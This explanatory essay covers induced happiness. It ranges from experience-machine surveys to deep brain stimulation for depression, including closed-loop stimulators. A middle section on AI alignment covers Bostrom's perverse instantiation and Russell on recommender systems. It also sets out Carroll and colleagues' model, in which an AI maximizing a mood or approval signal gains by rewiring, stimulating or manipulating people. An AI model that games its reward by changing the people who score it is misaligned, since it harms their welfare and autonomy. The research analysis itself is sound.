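Felipe De Brigard suggested in 2010 that people may instead refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. To test this, he told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

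*Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) supports this explanation with evidence that people value a gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. People would lose a familiar life whether they entered the machine or left it.

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's reversal turns the bias in the machine's favour instead of removing it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to avoid favouring either side. He asked students to choose between a machine and reality for a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in each and had enjoyed the machine far more. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in both.

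The last two surveys in the table (Weijers 2018, in *Experience Machine Experiments*) tested whether people refuse the machine because they don't want to lose their friends and families.

| Scenario | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 16% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described | 46% |
| Already in a machine, real life in prison | 87% |
| Already in a machine, real life as a rich artist | 50% |
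| Boris, with a more enjoyable life in the machine | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 10% |
| A new offer to enter, with clearer wording | 42% |
| The same offer, with family and friends already in their own machines | 68% |

Writers sometimes use the prison result to show how strong status quo bias is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for instance, reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed scenario, without mentioning that reality was a prison. Anyone might prefer an ordinary simulated life to prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students chose to keep a simulated life rather than take a real life of wealth. But De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so this was about a dozen people, and leaving the simulation would also have meant losing everyone they knew.

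Weijers attributes only 12 of the 40 percentage points between Nozick's result and Boris's to removing status quo bias. He attributes another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and the other 16 to removing further distractions, such as worries that the machine might break down. In his 2018 surveys, support rose by 26 points when participants' families and friends had already entered machines of their own. Many people who turn down the machine may care more about their family and friends than about reality itself.

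None of this shows that hedonism is true. Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable, so people could choose it for him and still believe that reality has some value. Rowland found that when the pleasure was equal, 73 of 81 participants chose reality.

The encyclopedia objects that Rowland gave participants no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A bigger problem is that participants give up nothing by choosing reality in this scenario, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism has a reason to choose it. The result therefore shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

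The surveys fit best with the view that both pleasure and reality matter to most people, and that enough pleasure can outweigh a loss of contact with reality. That would also explain why many more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that psychological biases may explain the refusals, and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Weijers, more cautiously, thinks Nozick's argument fails but that hedonists still have to answer Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy only because he doesn't know that his family and colleagues are deceiving him.

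An electrode is also much less drastic than Nozick's machine. At 4 volts, Synofzik's patient would still have gone home to his real flat and talked to real people, and only his feelings would have been different. The nearest comparison is a survey in which Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29% with the machine to 53% with the pill. The pill would not cut people off from reality, so those who refuse it must have another reason, perhaps that they want their feelings to suit their circumstances.

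### A cause without a reason

Schermer's main objection to induced happiness rests on her suggestion that happiness is meaningful only if it is a reasonable reaction to a person's circumstances, so that it has a reason and not merely a cause. *What's in a "smile?"* reports that stimulation near the nucleus accumbens during surgery produced euphoria and a smile on the side of the face opposite the electrode. This mood had an obvious cause but no apparent reason. Schermer thinks Nozick's criticism may apply even more strongly to such a mood than to his experience machine, which at least provides the experience of a friendship or a finished novel.

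One reply is that relief from misery needs no justification. At 1 volt, Synofzik's patient rated his anxiety at 8, and anxiety in a disorder like his often has no good reason either. We don't ask people to justify being pleased when a migraine lifts. Schermer accepts a version of this reply. She thinks that if every alternative had been tried, it might be paternalistic for a doctor to make a patient go on suffering because the doctor considers artificial happiness worthless.

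The reply doesn't cover all misery, though. Grief has a reason, and many bereaved people would not want electrical stimulation to take it away. The reply also justifies lowering the man's anxiety from 8, but not raising his happiness to 10.

The best argument that an induced good mood makes a life better may be that ordinary good moods often lack a reason too. People wake up cheerful after a good night's sleep, and some have had a sunny temperament since childhood. We don't usually think their lives are worse for it. The lack of a reason matters more when a mood conflicts with the facts, as when someone feels serene while their business collapses and so does nothing to save it.

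### The case for lasting artificial happiness

The philosopher David Pearce wants to give everyone something like that sunny temperament. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering and let people live on "gradients of bliss". In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), Gómez-Emilsson draws on Pearce's work to defend wireheading, by which he means changing the brain's reward system to keep a person happy all the time.

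Gómez-Emilsson observes that people tend to return to a personal level of happiness after good and bad events, and that some are lucky enough to have a high one. If these people have good lives, it is hard to see why gaining a high level later in life would be bad, provided the method had no other ill effects.

Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson argue that raised mood can increase motivation, although many people imagine that permanently happy people would lie around doing nothing. Gómez-Emilsson distinguishes the "slow" euphoria of opioids or a hug from the "fast" euphoria of stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something great, which makes people keener to explore, work and meet others. Depression provides some support for the link between mood and motivation, since people who enjoy nothing usually struggle to do anything. But Berridge's experiments show that motivation can rise without enjoyment,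 so a treatment that makes someone more driven does not necessarily make them happier.

Gómez-Emilsson concedes that existing methods have problems. The brain adapts to drugs, leaving the user anxious or depressed between doses. He believes electrodes avoid this, but that some people would keep pressing the button and neglect everything else. Euphoria that comes on quickly also reinforces whatever the person is doing at the time. People on methamphetamine may repeat one enjoyable task for tens of hours, and he sees the same narrowing of interests in mania and in some cases of DBS.

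To prevent this, he proposes rewiring the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes a different kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Leona and Link, are energetic in the morning, creative and contemplative in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They keep learning and can move on from any state. He also wants such people to accurately understand their physical and social surroundings.

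Nobody knows how to build this, and Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars. The idea is stronger as an argument about welfare than as a plan. Leona and Link have friends, knowledge and useful work as well as pleasure, so even an objective-list theorist could say that their lives go well. The experience machine objection doesn't apply to them either, because they live in the real world.

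### Hypomania as a limit

With present electrodes, trying to raise mood and motivation together can lead to hypomania. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who had been ill for eight years. Stimulation through one contact made him hypomanic and hypersexual. The symptoms got worse at 3 volts or more and subsided when his doctors reduced the amplitude to 1 volt.

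At 3 volts, Synofzik's patient felt close to normal. His electrodes were in a different place, so doctors can't set a single safe voltage limit for all patients. They can't rely on the patient's rating either, because hypomania can feel wonderful. Someone who gives a rating of 10 may be very happy, or may be hypomanic and about to spend all their money.

The difference is more likely to show in how the person sleeps, spends money and treats other people. Synofzik and his colleagues therefore recommend assessing an induced mood by its effects on each part of the patient's life. The same elation might help a shy man make friends but also lead him to take foolish risks at work.

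Hypomania is a reason to limit artificial happiness, but it doesn't show that happiness without impaired judgment would be bad. Even a hedonist would want to avoid hypomania, because the debts and broken relationships it leads to cause suffering later. Doctors may also use the diagnosis too freely. Schermer notes that calling a patient's good mood a symptom of mania makes it easier for a doctor to dismiss, and she thinks DBS could well raise mood without causing mania.

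### Mood as information

Synofzik's reason for telling his patient to leave room for mood swings would apply even without hypomania. People's moods partly reflect how their lives are going. Low spirits in a bad job can push someone to leave it, and delight in a new friend's company is a reason to see more of them. A man whose happiness is fixed at 10 out of 10 loses this guidance, and even the best news could not raise his score.

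Pearce's gradients of bliss are meant to solve this problem. Suppose someone's mood normally ranges from 2 on a bad day to 6 on a good one. If a treatment raised the whole range by four points, a bad day would be a 6 and a good day a 10. The person could still tell which job or which friends suited them, because the differences in mood would be the same size.

It is unclear whether the same drop in mood would affect behaviour equally from a higher starting point. A fall from 6 to 2 makes people miserable enough to change their lives, while someone who falls from 10 to 6 still feels fine and may not bother. Fear would be particularly hard to replace, since it has to interrupt people who are enjoying themselves.

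But the same argument supports treatment when someone is ill. Someone whose anxiety stays at 8 whatever happens can't use it to tell danger from safety, just as someone in constant bliss can't use their mood to do so. Synofzik's patient could feel better or worse as things changed when the stimulation was set to 3 volts, which makes that setting preferable to 1 volt or 4 volts.

The argument is much less persuasive against a small increase. The man had asked to be a little happier, not to feel permanently high, and a setting slightly above 3 volts might have given him that while still letting his mood vary. Synofzik could have tried such a setting for a few weeks while someone close to the man watched for signs of hypomania. That would have provided a little of the evidence that he and his colleagues found lacking. Instead, the man went home on 3 volts and soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

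## Why a system that maximizes mood has reason to change the person

Synofzik used his patient's happiness ratings to help choose a voltage, but he did not try to maximize them. A system trained to maximize the ratings would have chosen 4 volts, regardless of Synofzik's reasons for stopping at 3. Since the early 2000s, some writers on AI have argued that a capable enough system would go further and change people to make them easier to please.

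### From smiling faces to electrodes

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then use what these machines learned to reward far more intelligent machines when people were happy and penalize them when people were unhappy. Hibbard described this as a kind of unconditional love for all humans.

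Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine could meet its goal without doing anyone any good. In a 2003 message that Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he wrote that either a euphoria drug or an enormous number of tiny mannequins would satisfy the goal.

The mannequins got most of the attention. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognize expressions better than any human and would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. Hibbard (2006) also complained in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky was confusing reinforcement learning, the general method of learning from a score, with one particular type of neural network. Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* that any set of example photographs fits a huge number of ideas of what a smile is. If the examples include no molecule-sized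 smile, they don't determine whether one counts.

The essay also makes an argument that doesn't depend on whether Hibbard was right about recognition. Suppose the machine identifies smiles exactly as Hibbard would. While it is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing people, so it will seem to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile. An anonymous commenter under the essay thought a drug in the water supply would have been a better example, because the people who drank it really would be content.

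By 2008, Hibbard had replaced facial expressions with "long-term life satisfaction", which a frozen smile would not provide. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that the AI would maximize its reward by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. He added that this made the argument about smiley faces moot.

The best-known version is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI achieving a goal in a way its programmers never imagined. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes through his examples. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make people happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and leaves the current on. Bostrom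 accepts that the AI might understand that the programmers meant something else, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

The electrode example assumes that the current would give pleasure, which the Alignment Forum's reference entry *Wireheading* also questions. If the current produced only wanting, Bostrom's AI would have failed to make anyone happy and would need a better method. But a system scored on how often people ask for more would do very well with such electrodes. Which outcome we should worry about depends on the signal the designers choose.

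In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell applies similar reasoning to software that people already use. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes the passage. An algorithm that maximizes clicks could learn what each user likes and show them that, but Russell argues that it can get more clicks by changing users' preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. The algorithm doesn't need to be superintelligent or misunderstand an instruction to do this.

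### The argument and its weak points

These versions differ in how powerful the system is and what it does to people, but they share most of their reasoning:

1. Designers score a learning system on a signal of a person's mood or approval.
2. The signal can rise without the person's welfare rising.
3. The system's actions can change the person who gives the signal.
4. With enough optimization, the system will find the actions that raise the signal most, including any that work by changing the person.
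5. Therefore the system will tend to change the person in whatever ways raise the signal, whether or not they raise welfare.

A system might raise its mood score by changing people for the better, as therapists and teachers often do. But the score gives it no reason to prefer a helpful change to a harmful one that raises the signal equally.

Designers could avoid premise 1 by not giving the system a fixed score to maximize. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about their true objective and therefore defer more to people. Such a machine would treat a happiness rating as evidence of what a patient wants, and could give less weight to a rating of 10 from someone who had stopped sleeping. This would help when ratings are misleading, but less when the stimulation changes what the patient actually wants. A machine that correctly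 inferred the patient's present wishes would infer a wish for more current, and it would still need a way to determine whether that wish should count.

A hedonist will reject premise 2 if the signal accurately measures pleasure over a whole life, but no current signal does. Portenoy's patient kept turning up her stimulator while her health and family life deteriorated, so a system scored on her use of the dial would have counted her worst period as its greatest success. Hibbard was optimistic for a different reason. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he argues that people learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, and that much more intelligent machines should be able to do the same. This may narrow the gap between the signal and welfare, but his 2012 admission shows the limit of this reply, since a machine that measured satisfaction perfectly could still lower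 what it takes to satisfy someone.

Premise 3 is beyond dispute for electrodes, but for software it is an empirical claim. Russell told the World Economic Forum in 2022 that hundreds of nudges a day can move people "a long way" in their beliefs and preferences. That is plausible, but he was asserting it rather than reporting a measurement, and the forum poster calls his claim about recommender systems bold and surprising and asks what evidence supports it.

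Premise 4 is the most doubtful when the change is hard to bring about. A system can only learn from what it tries or what its data contain, and it may never find a way of changing people that raises their measured mood. Bostrom avoids this problem by imagining an AI with almost unlimited abilities, and the IEET essay expresses uncertainty about how seriously to take such remote possibilities. But a system needs little intelligence to find such a change if there are only a few options. A simple program could have tried Synofzik's five voltages and found the one with the highest rating without understanding what happiness is.

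### A model of a person who changes

The argument that a system can gain by changing a person doesn't specify when this happens. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model to answer this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods train a system on a fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Every action by the system can change both the outside world and this state, so the same person may give the same action a low score today and a high one tomorrow.

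Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at -100, but at +100 once converted. Purely as an illustration, the same numbers can describe a mood stimulator. Suppose a patient starts with the device off and scores a period of stimulation at -100, but once stimulated, scores further stimulation at +100. Leaving the device off scores 0 in either state and returns the patient to the unstimulated state.

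If the score at each step comes from the patient as they are at that moment, constant stimulation over H steps earns:

total = -100 + 100(H - 1) = 100(H - 2)

Stimulating the patient gives a total of -100 over one step, 0 over two and 800 over ten. Never stimulating gives 0, so stimulating gives a higher total whenever H, the number of steps, is above 2. This is because the patient objects only once, before being stimulated, and approves at every later step. The system gains by changing the patient's mind, so it has an influence incentive.

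With different numbers, stimulation would still eventually give the higher total score, though it might take more or fewer steps. If the unstimulated patient scored the first step at -1,000, stimulation would give the higher total from the twelfth step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always gain by making the change. The person's initial objection lowers the score only once, so a long run of higher scores will outweigh it.

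The unstimulated patient could object more strongly, but to deter a system that plans H steps ahead, they would have to give the first step a score of -100(H - 1) or lower. Carroll and colleagues point out that the stimulated patient could then raise their own scores, and so on without end.

A hedonist might instead argue that the system should stimulate the patient because, if the numbers are right, the patient gives up 100 points once and gets 100 points many times over. This argument assumes that we can add up scores over time and that a point from the stimulated patient is worth the same as a point from the unstimulated one. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The argument also assumes that the scores measure how well the patient is doing, and hypomania is a good reason to doubt that.

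### Letting the initial self judge

An obvious remedy is to have the patient judge everything from the state they were in before the system acted. Leentjens and his colleagues did something similar when they switched off their manic patient's stimulator before asking him to choose. In the illustration, the unstimulated patient would score every step of stimulation at -100, so the best policy would be to leave the device off.

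The result depends on the state the patient starts in. The table gives totals over ten steps.

| Whose scores count | Constant stimulation | No stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| The patient at each moment, starting unstimulated | 800 | 0 |
| The patient at the start, unstimulated | -1,000 | 0 |
| The patient at the start, already stimulated | 1,000 | 0 |
| The patient at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

If the designers collect the patient's scores while the stimulator is on, the system will keep it on. If the current then fails for a while and the unstimulated patient asks for the device to stay off, the system will switch it on again, because it still uses the earlier scores. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking the patient again at regular intervals may not help, because the patient will give the same answer as long as the system keeps stimulating them.

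A person can get locked into a bad state without an electrode. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. He might have come to question them later, but the chatbot keeps encouraging them because he originally approved of them.

An AI that judges outcomes by the standards of a person's initial self can still have an incentive to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into writing poetry, and once he is a poet he hates it. He then scores his life at -10 at every step, while the AI keeps encouraging him, as his former self would have wanted.

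If outcomes are judged only by what the patient wants at the end, the patient's original objections carry no weight. The system then has reason to stimulate even when it plans only one step ahead, because the person judging the result has already been stimulated. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate a reply after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

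Their most important example may be Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it has, she is glad and wants it to nudge her in future. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana and stop the AI from converting Bob. No rule based only on the scores can give both answers. The approval of Denys's happy patient was just as ambiguous.

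The model may leave out information that distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the new preference rests on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever collect all the relevant information and build it into the scores.

### Planning less far ahead

Designers can also shorten the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose scores the system counts. The stimulator in the illustration gains nothing by starting if it counts only the next one or two steps. A short horizon rules out any influence that takes longer to work, and it leaves the system less time to make up for the person's initial objections.

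But some influence brings reward immediately and does harm later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, users reward clickbait at first and then lose faith in the recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it because it takes the later loss into account. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The harms of hypomania also come late, so a system that optimizes only the next rating would not account for them.

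A short planning horizon doesn't protect a patient who is already being stimulated. The patient scores the next step of stimulation at +100, so even a system that plans only one step ahead will keep the device on.

The effect of a two-step limit also depends on how long a step is. If a device collects a rating every minute, two steps are over before most side effects appear, but if it collects one a month, it has plenty of time to change someone. For depression, a short horizon would rule out much of the benefit, because Mayberg's patients improved gradually over months.

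### Eight objectives

No planning horizon removes every incentive to influence the person, so Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies them to the stimulator example, with the device off at the start.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | On | It pays to make the person easier to please |
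| Final reward | The person at the end | On | Earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Off | It can lock in a bad starting state |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | Off | It can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Off | It often permits only inaction |
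| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Off | It ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | The designers have to know which state is right |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach | Off | One objecting state can block any action |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The last objective, which they proposed themselves, allows a policy only if, in every state they could reach, the person would rate it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it selects one whose rating can't be raised in any state without lowering it in another. It would allow stimulation that relieved a tremor if the patient wanted the stimulation both with the current on and with it off. It would never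 allow the trainer to nudge Diana, because she objects to being nudged when she is tired.

Most of these objectives would keep the stimulator off, which looks sensible in the illustration because the unstimulated patient dislikes the current. All eight fail in other examples, each of which is meant to prove only that the objective can go wrong somewhere. An objective that would ruin Derek's life might be adequate for a device with a narrow medical purpose. The examples also use invented numbers, and Carroll and colleagues say that readers may disagree with their judgments about which outcomes are acceptable. The examples do show that a designer can't choose one of these objectives and trust it in every setting.

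They say a system influences a person if it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it has this effect. Their definition is wider than the one used above for the stimulator, because it includes changes that are only side effects of raising the score. It also requires specifying what doing nothing would be. For a stimulator, that means switching it off, but a recommender system has to show something, and it isn't obvious which selection of posts would count as doing nothing.

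Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They suggest that AI systems might learn to make acceptable compromises, much as people often help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of which of those wishes should count.

### Limiting how much a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the most cautious of the eight objectives would often recommend doing nothing in practice. They slightly overstate this when they suggest that inaction always satisfies the objective. Inaction always meets the requirement to be no worse than inaction, but the objective selects another option whenever that option is better as judged from every state.

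Their own proposal accepts that any system people use for long will change their preferences, and sets limits on how much. They compare a person's expected preferences with the system to those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The difference between the two at each step is the gap, and the system must satisfy two conditions:

gap at every step ≤ δ

sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ B

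The designers choose δ and B. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written, it limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of just under δ. Even a limit on the rate of change might not separate good changes from bad ones, because a limit strict enough to prevent sudden elation might also have prevented the sudden calm that Mayberg's first patient felt.

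One of Kanwal and Tran's other conditions is that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. This would protect Bob but still let the trainer nudge Diana. It would do little to protect a patient with a stimulator, because a current can raise mood without causing any false belief. Another condition is that the person should endorse what has happened when they look back on it. The person as they are at the end makes that judgment, so this condition has the same weakness as the final-reward objective.

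*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individuals to groups. It examines how closely AI should follow people's current values when circumstances change and members of a population differ. In a group, a system might affect people who never use it, through the friends and colleagues who do.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large the limits should be or which baseline to use, and they recognize that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline for addiction. If someone had fitted Portenoy's patient with such a system at her worst point, a strict limit on changing her preferences would have protected her compulsion.

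## Brain stimulators that adjust themselves to a patient's mood

Carroll and colleagues' argument depends on a system that can change how a person feels and then adjust itself to the result. Surgeons have already implanted a few such devices in people with depression. Most follow rules that researchers wrote, although one or two may learn during use. The effects they could have on a patient depend first on how reliably stimulation changes mood, and trials have produced conflicting results on that.

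### How well stimulation relieves depression

In a sham-controlled trial, every patient has electrodes, but some get no current, and neither the patients nor the people who rate their symptoms know which ones. Two large trials of this kind failed, according to *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression* by Krystal, Chang and colleagues. One, published in 2015, tested 29 patients with electrodes in the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, an area that includes the nucleus accumbens. In that trial, 20% of patients responded to active stimulation and 14% to sham. The other, published in 2017, tested stimulation of Mayberg's target, near the base of the brain, in 90 patients, of whom 20% responded to active stimulation and 17% to sham. It ended at its midpoint because an interim analysis showed it was unlikely to succeed.

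Earlier studies of the same targets had much better results. *Neuromodulation for treatment-resistant depression* gives response rates for the ventral capsule of 53% after a year and 71% after about three years. But those studies were open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew the current was on, and both hoped the surgery would work. Patients also tend to enter a trial when they feel at their worst, so some would improve anyway. The sham groups give a rough idea of the size of these effects, since about one patient in six responded without any current.

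The failed trials were also limited by how doctors had to choose each patient's settings. Relief from DBS can take months, but doctors had to rely on immediate effects and then wait weeks to see whether they had chosen well. Stimulation at a standard site did not clearly outperform sham stimulation during the blinded period, but this does not rule out that it can relieve depression.

A more recent trial had better results. *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 26 patients in Shanghai who received stimulation of the nucleus accumbens and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small neighbouring structure involved in fear and anxiety. At the last open-label follow-up, after 19 months on average, 13 patients had responded, meaning that their depression scores had fallen by at least half.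 Nine of those 13, or 35% of all the patients, were in remission. Spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain that many remissions, since the one-year remission rate under ordinary treatment is about 3.5%, according to *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021).

The Shanghai patients' depression and anxiety improved more clearly than their ability to feel pleasure, where the change was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. So even a fairly successful treatment at a site that includes the accumbens did not reliably restore enjoyment.

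After at least six months, the patients had two weeks of active and two weeks of sham stimulation in random order. *Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis-Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression* reports that they scored 9.8 points better on the depression scale with active stimulation, a large difference. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that patients could tell which setting they were on. Someone who has felt better for months may well feel worse just from realizing that the device is off. An earlier blinded trial in eight patients, *No Consistent Antidepressant Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation of the Bed Nucleus*, did not find a consistent benefit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the trial's small size and the lack of individually tailored settings.

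Stimulation may also have opposite effects on different people. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes preliminary results from Michael Fox's team on electrodes connected to a brain circuit linked to depression. Severely depressed patients improved when doctors stimulated this circuit, but patients who had not been depressed became depressed. If that holds up, increasing stimulation won't always improve mood, and a device would have to take account of the patient's existing state, which is the main argument for closed-loop stimulation.

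### From recording to current

A closed-loop stimulator for mood repeats four steps:

1. **Record.** An electrode picks up electrical activity from a chosen part of the brain.
2. **Decode.** Software turns the recording into an estimate of the patient's state, such as "symptoms high" or "symptoms low".
3. **Decide.** A controller uses the estimate to choose whether to stimulate, and sometimes how strongly.
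4. **Stimulate.** The device delivers the current, which changes the brain activity that it will record next.

The second step is much harder for depression than for Parkinson's disease. A neurologist can watch a hand shake and check whether the beta rhythm rises with it. Researchers decoding mood have to train the software on patients' ratings of their own mood, so the decoder can be no better than those ratings. The fourth step is also difficult, because the stimulating current leaves electrical artifacts in the recording. Wang and colleagues recorded only with the stimulation off for this reason, but a working device would have to record during stimulation or in short pauses.

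### The first patient in San Francisco

Scangos and her colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, closed this loop for a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had failed to help her. The team implanted ten temporary electrodes across both sides of her brain, then spent ten days looking for a signal that rose and fell with her symptoms and a place where stimulation relieved them.

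To find the signal, the researchers needed the patient's mood to vary, so she recalled events from her life, watched films and used social media. She rated her depression and anxiety many times, and the researchers grouped the ratings into a more severe and a less severe state. They used 35 brain recordings, each 15 minutes long, to train a model to tell the two states apart. The only feature required was the strength of gamma activity in the amygdala, a fast rhythm above about 30 hertz. The model identified her state correctly 77% of the time on recordings it had not been trained on.

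Stimulating the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum worked best, improving her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. This site is strongly connected to the amygdala. The team had usable recordings from five trials, and amygdala gamma fell in the two where her symptoms improved but not in the other three. That fits the idea that lowering gamma relieves depression, but five trials are too few to show it.

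In a second operation, surgeons gave her a permanent stimulator that US regulators had approved for epilepsy. One lead recorded from the right amygdala and the other stimulated the right ventral capsule. The device only recorded for the first two and a half months, while the researchers tuned its detector. They then switched on a simple rule:

if amygdala gamma crosses the threshold within a 2-second window, stimulate for 6 seconds at 1 milliampere, at most 300 times a day

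The researchers limited stimulation to 300 bursts a day, or half an hour of current, after finding that the detector fired 468 times on an average day and that stimulation into the evening disturbed the woman's sleep. They also kept the bursts too weak for her to feel. At 2 milliamperes she noticed the current, and in some trials it helped her less.

The morning after the device started, her own rating of her depression had dropped from 77 to 23. On a standard clinical scale, her score fell from 33 to 14 in the first 12 days, and some months later it was below 10, which counts as remission.

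There was no sham period, and the clinicians who rated her sometimes knew what stimulation she was getting, so expectation may explain part of her improvement. The case is also weaker evidence for tying stimulation to brain activity than for the stimulation itself. On 81% of days she reached the daily limit, on average at about 7.40 in the evening, and received nothing more until seven the next morning. On those days she got the same half hour of current however she felt. Her brain activity determined when the bursts came but had little effect on how many she got, so a timer that delivered 300 bursts a day might have worked just as well.

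The researchers designed the rest of their trial to test this. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes three conditions that each patient goes through in random order, without knowing which is which: bursts triggered by the brain signal, bursts on a fixed schedule, and sham stimulation. If the triggered bursts clearly work better than the scheduled ones, that would show that decoding the brain signal matters.

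The later patients have so far mainly shown that the method can be repeated. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* covers the first four patients. In each, the team found at least one site where stimulation repeatedly brought immediate relief, and the triggered bursts could lead to lasting improvement. Krystal and colleagues, who list six participants, still call the evidence preliminary.

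### Other signals for mood

Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine recorded activity in the prefrontal cortex of three people with severe depression and trained decoders to estimate how depressed each person was. Among decoders limited to a single region, those using the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, gave the best estimates for all three people. When decoders could use every region, the most informative combination of regions and brain rhythms differed from person to person. A decoder built for one patient may therefore be of little use for another.

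The Baylor team used such recordings to choose settings, not to adjust them from moment to moment. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression Informed by Intracranial Recordings* reports that the team calculated the first patient's stimulation from the recordings, and that the patient's symptoms went into remission in a double-blind phase. *Aperiodic (1/f) Neural Activity Robustly Tracks Symptom Severity Changes in Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2025) reports a signal that tracked the severity of depression in all five participants and may transfer better between people. The signal is how steeply the brain's background activity, excluding its rhythms, weakens at higher frequencies.

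Valerie Voon, the senior researcher on the Shanghai trial, has proposed adjusting stimulation according to theta activity (4 to 8 hertz) in the bed nucleus. In the University of Cambridge's *Deep brain stimulation successful for one in two patients*, she explains that a device could increase the current when theta is high, because the patient is then anxious, and reduce it when theta is low.

The data support this proposal only modestly. Nine patients rated their mood and anxiety after 110 short recordings. Theta rose with anxiety, but the correlation was 0.24, so theta accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the anxiety ratings. It did not correlate significantly with mood. Theta was more informative over longer periods. It had a correlation of 0.42 with depression scores during the blinded phase, and active stimulation lowered theta. A device could perhaps use theta to check every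 few days whether the treatment was working. If it used theta to adjust stimulation from minute to minute, it would often be responding to something other than how the patient felt.

### Fixed rules and controllers that learn

The researchers used machine learning to find the gamma signal in Scangos's patient, but the device did not learn as it operated. It followed a rule that stayed the same until the researchers changed it. Most adaptive stimulators work this way, with people learning what works and adjusting the rules. In the study of eight Parkinson's patients who tried adaptive stimulation at home, doctors needed an average of seven sessions to adjust each patient's settings, and the current then varied within a range of only about 0.6 milliamperes.

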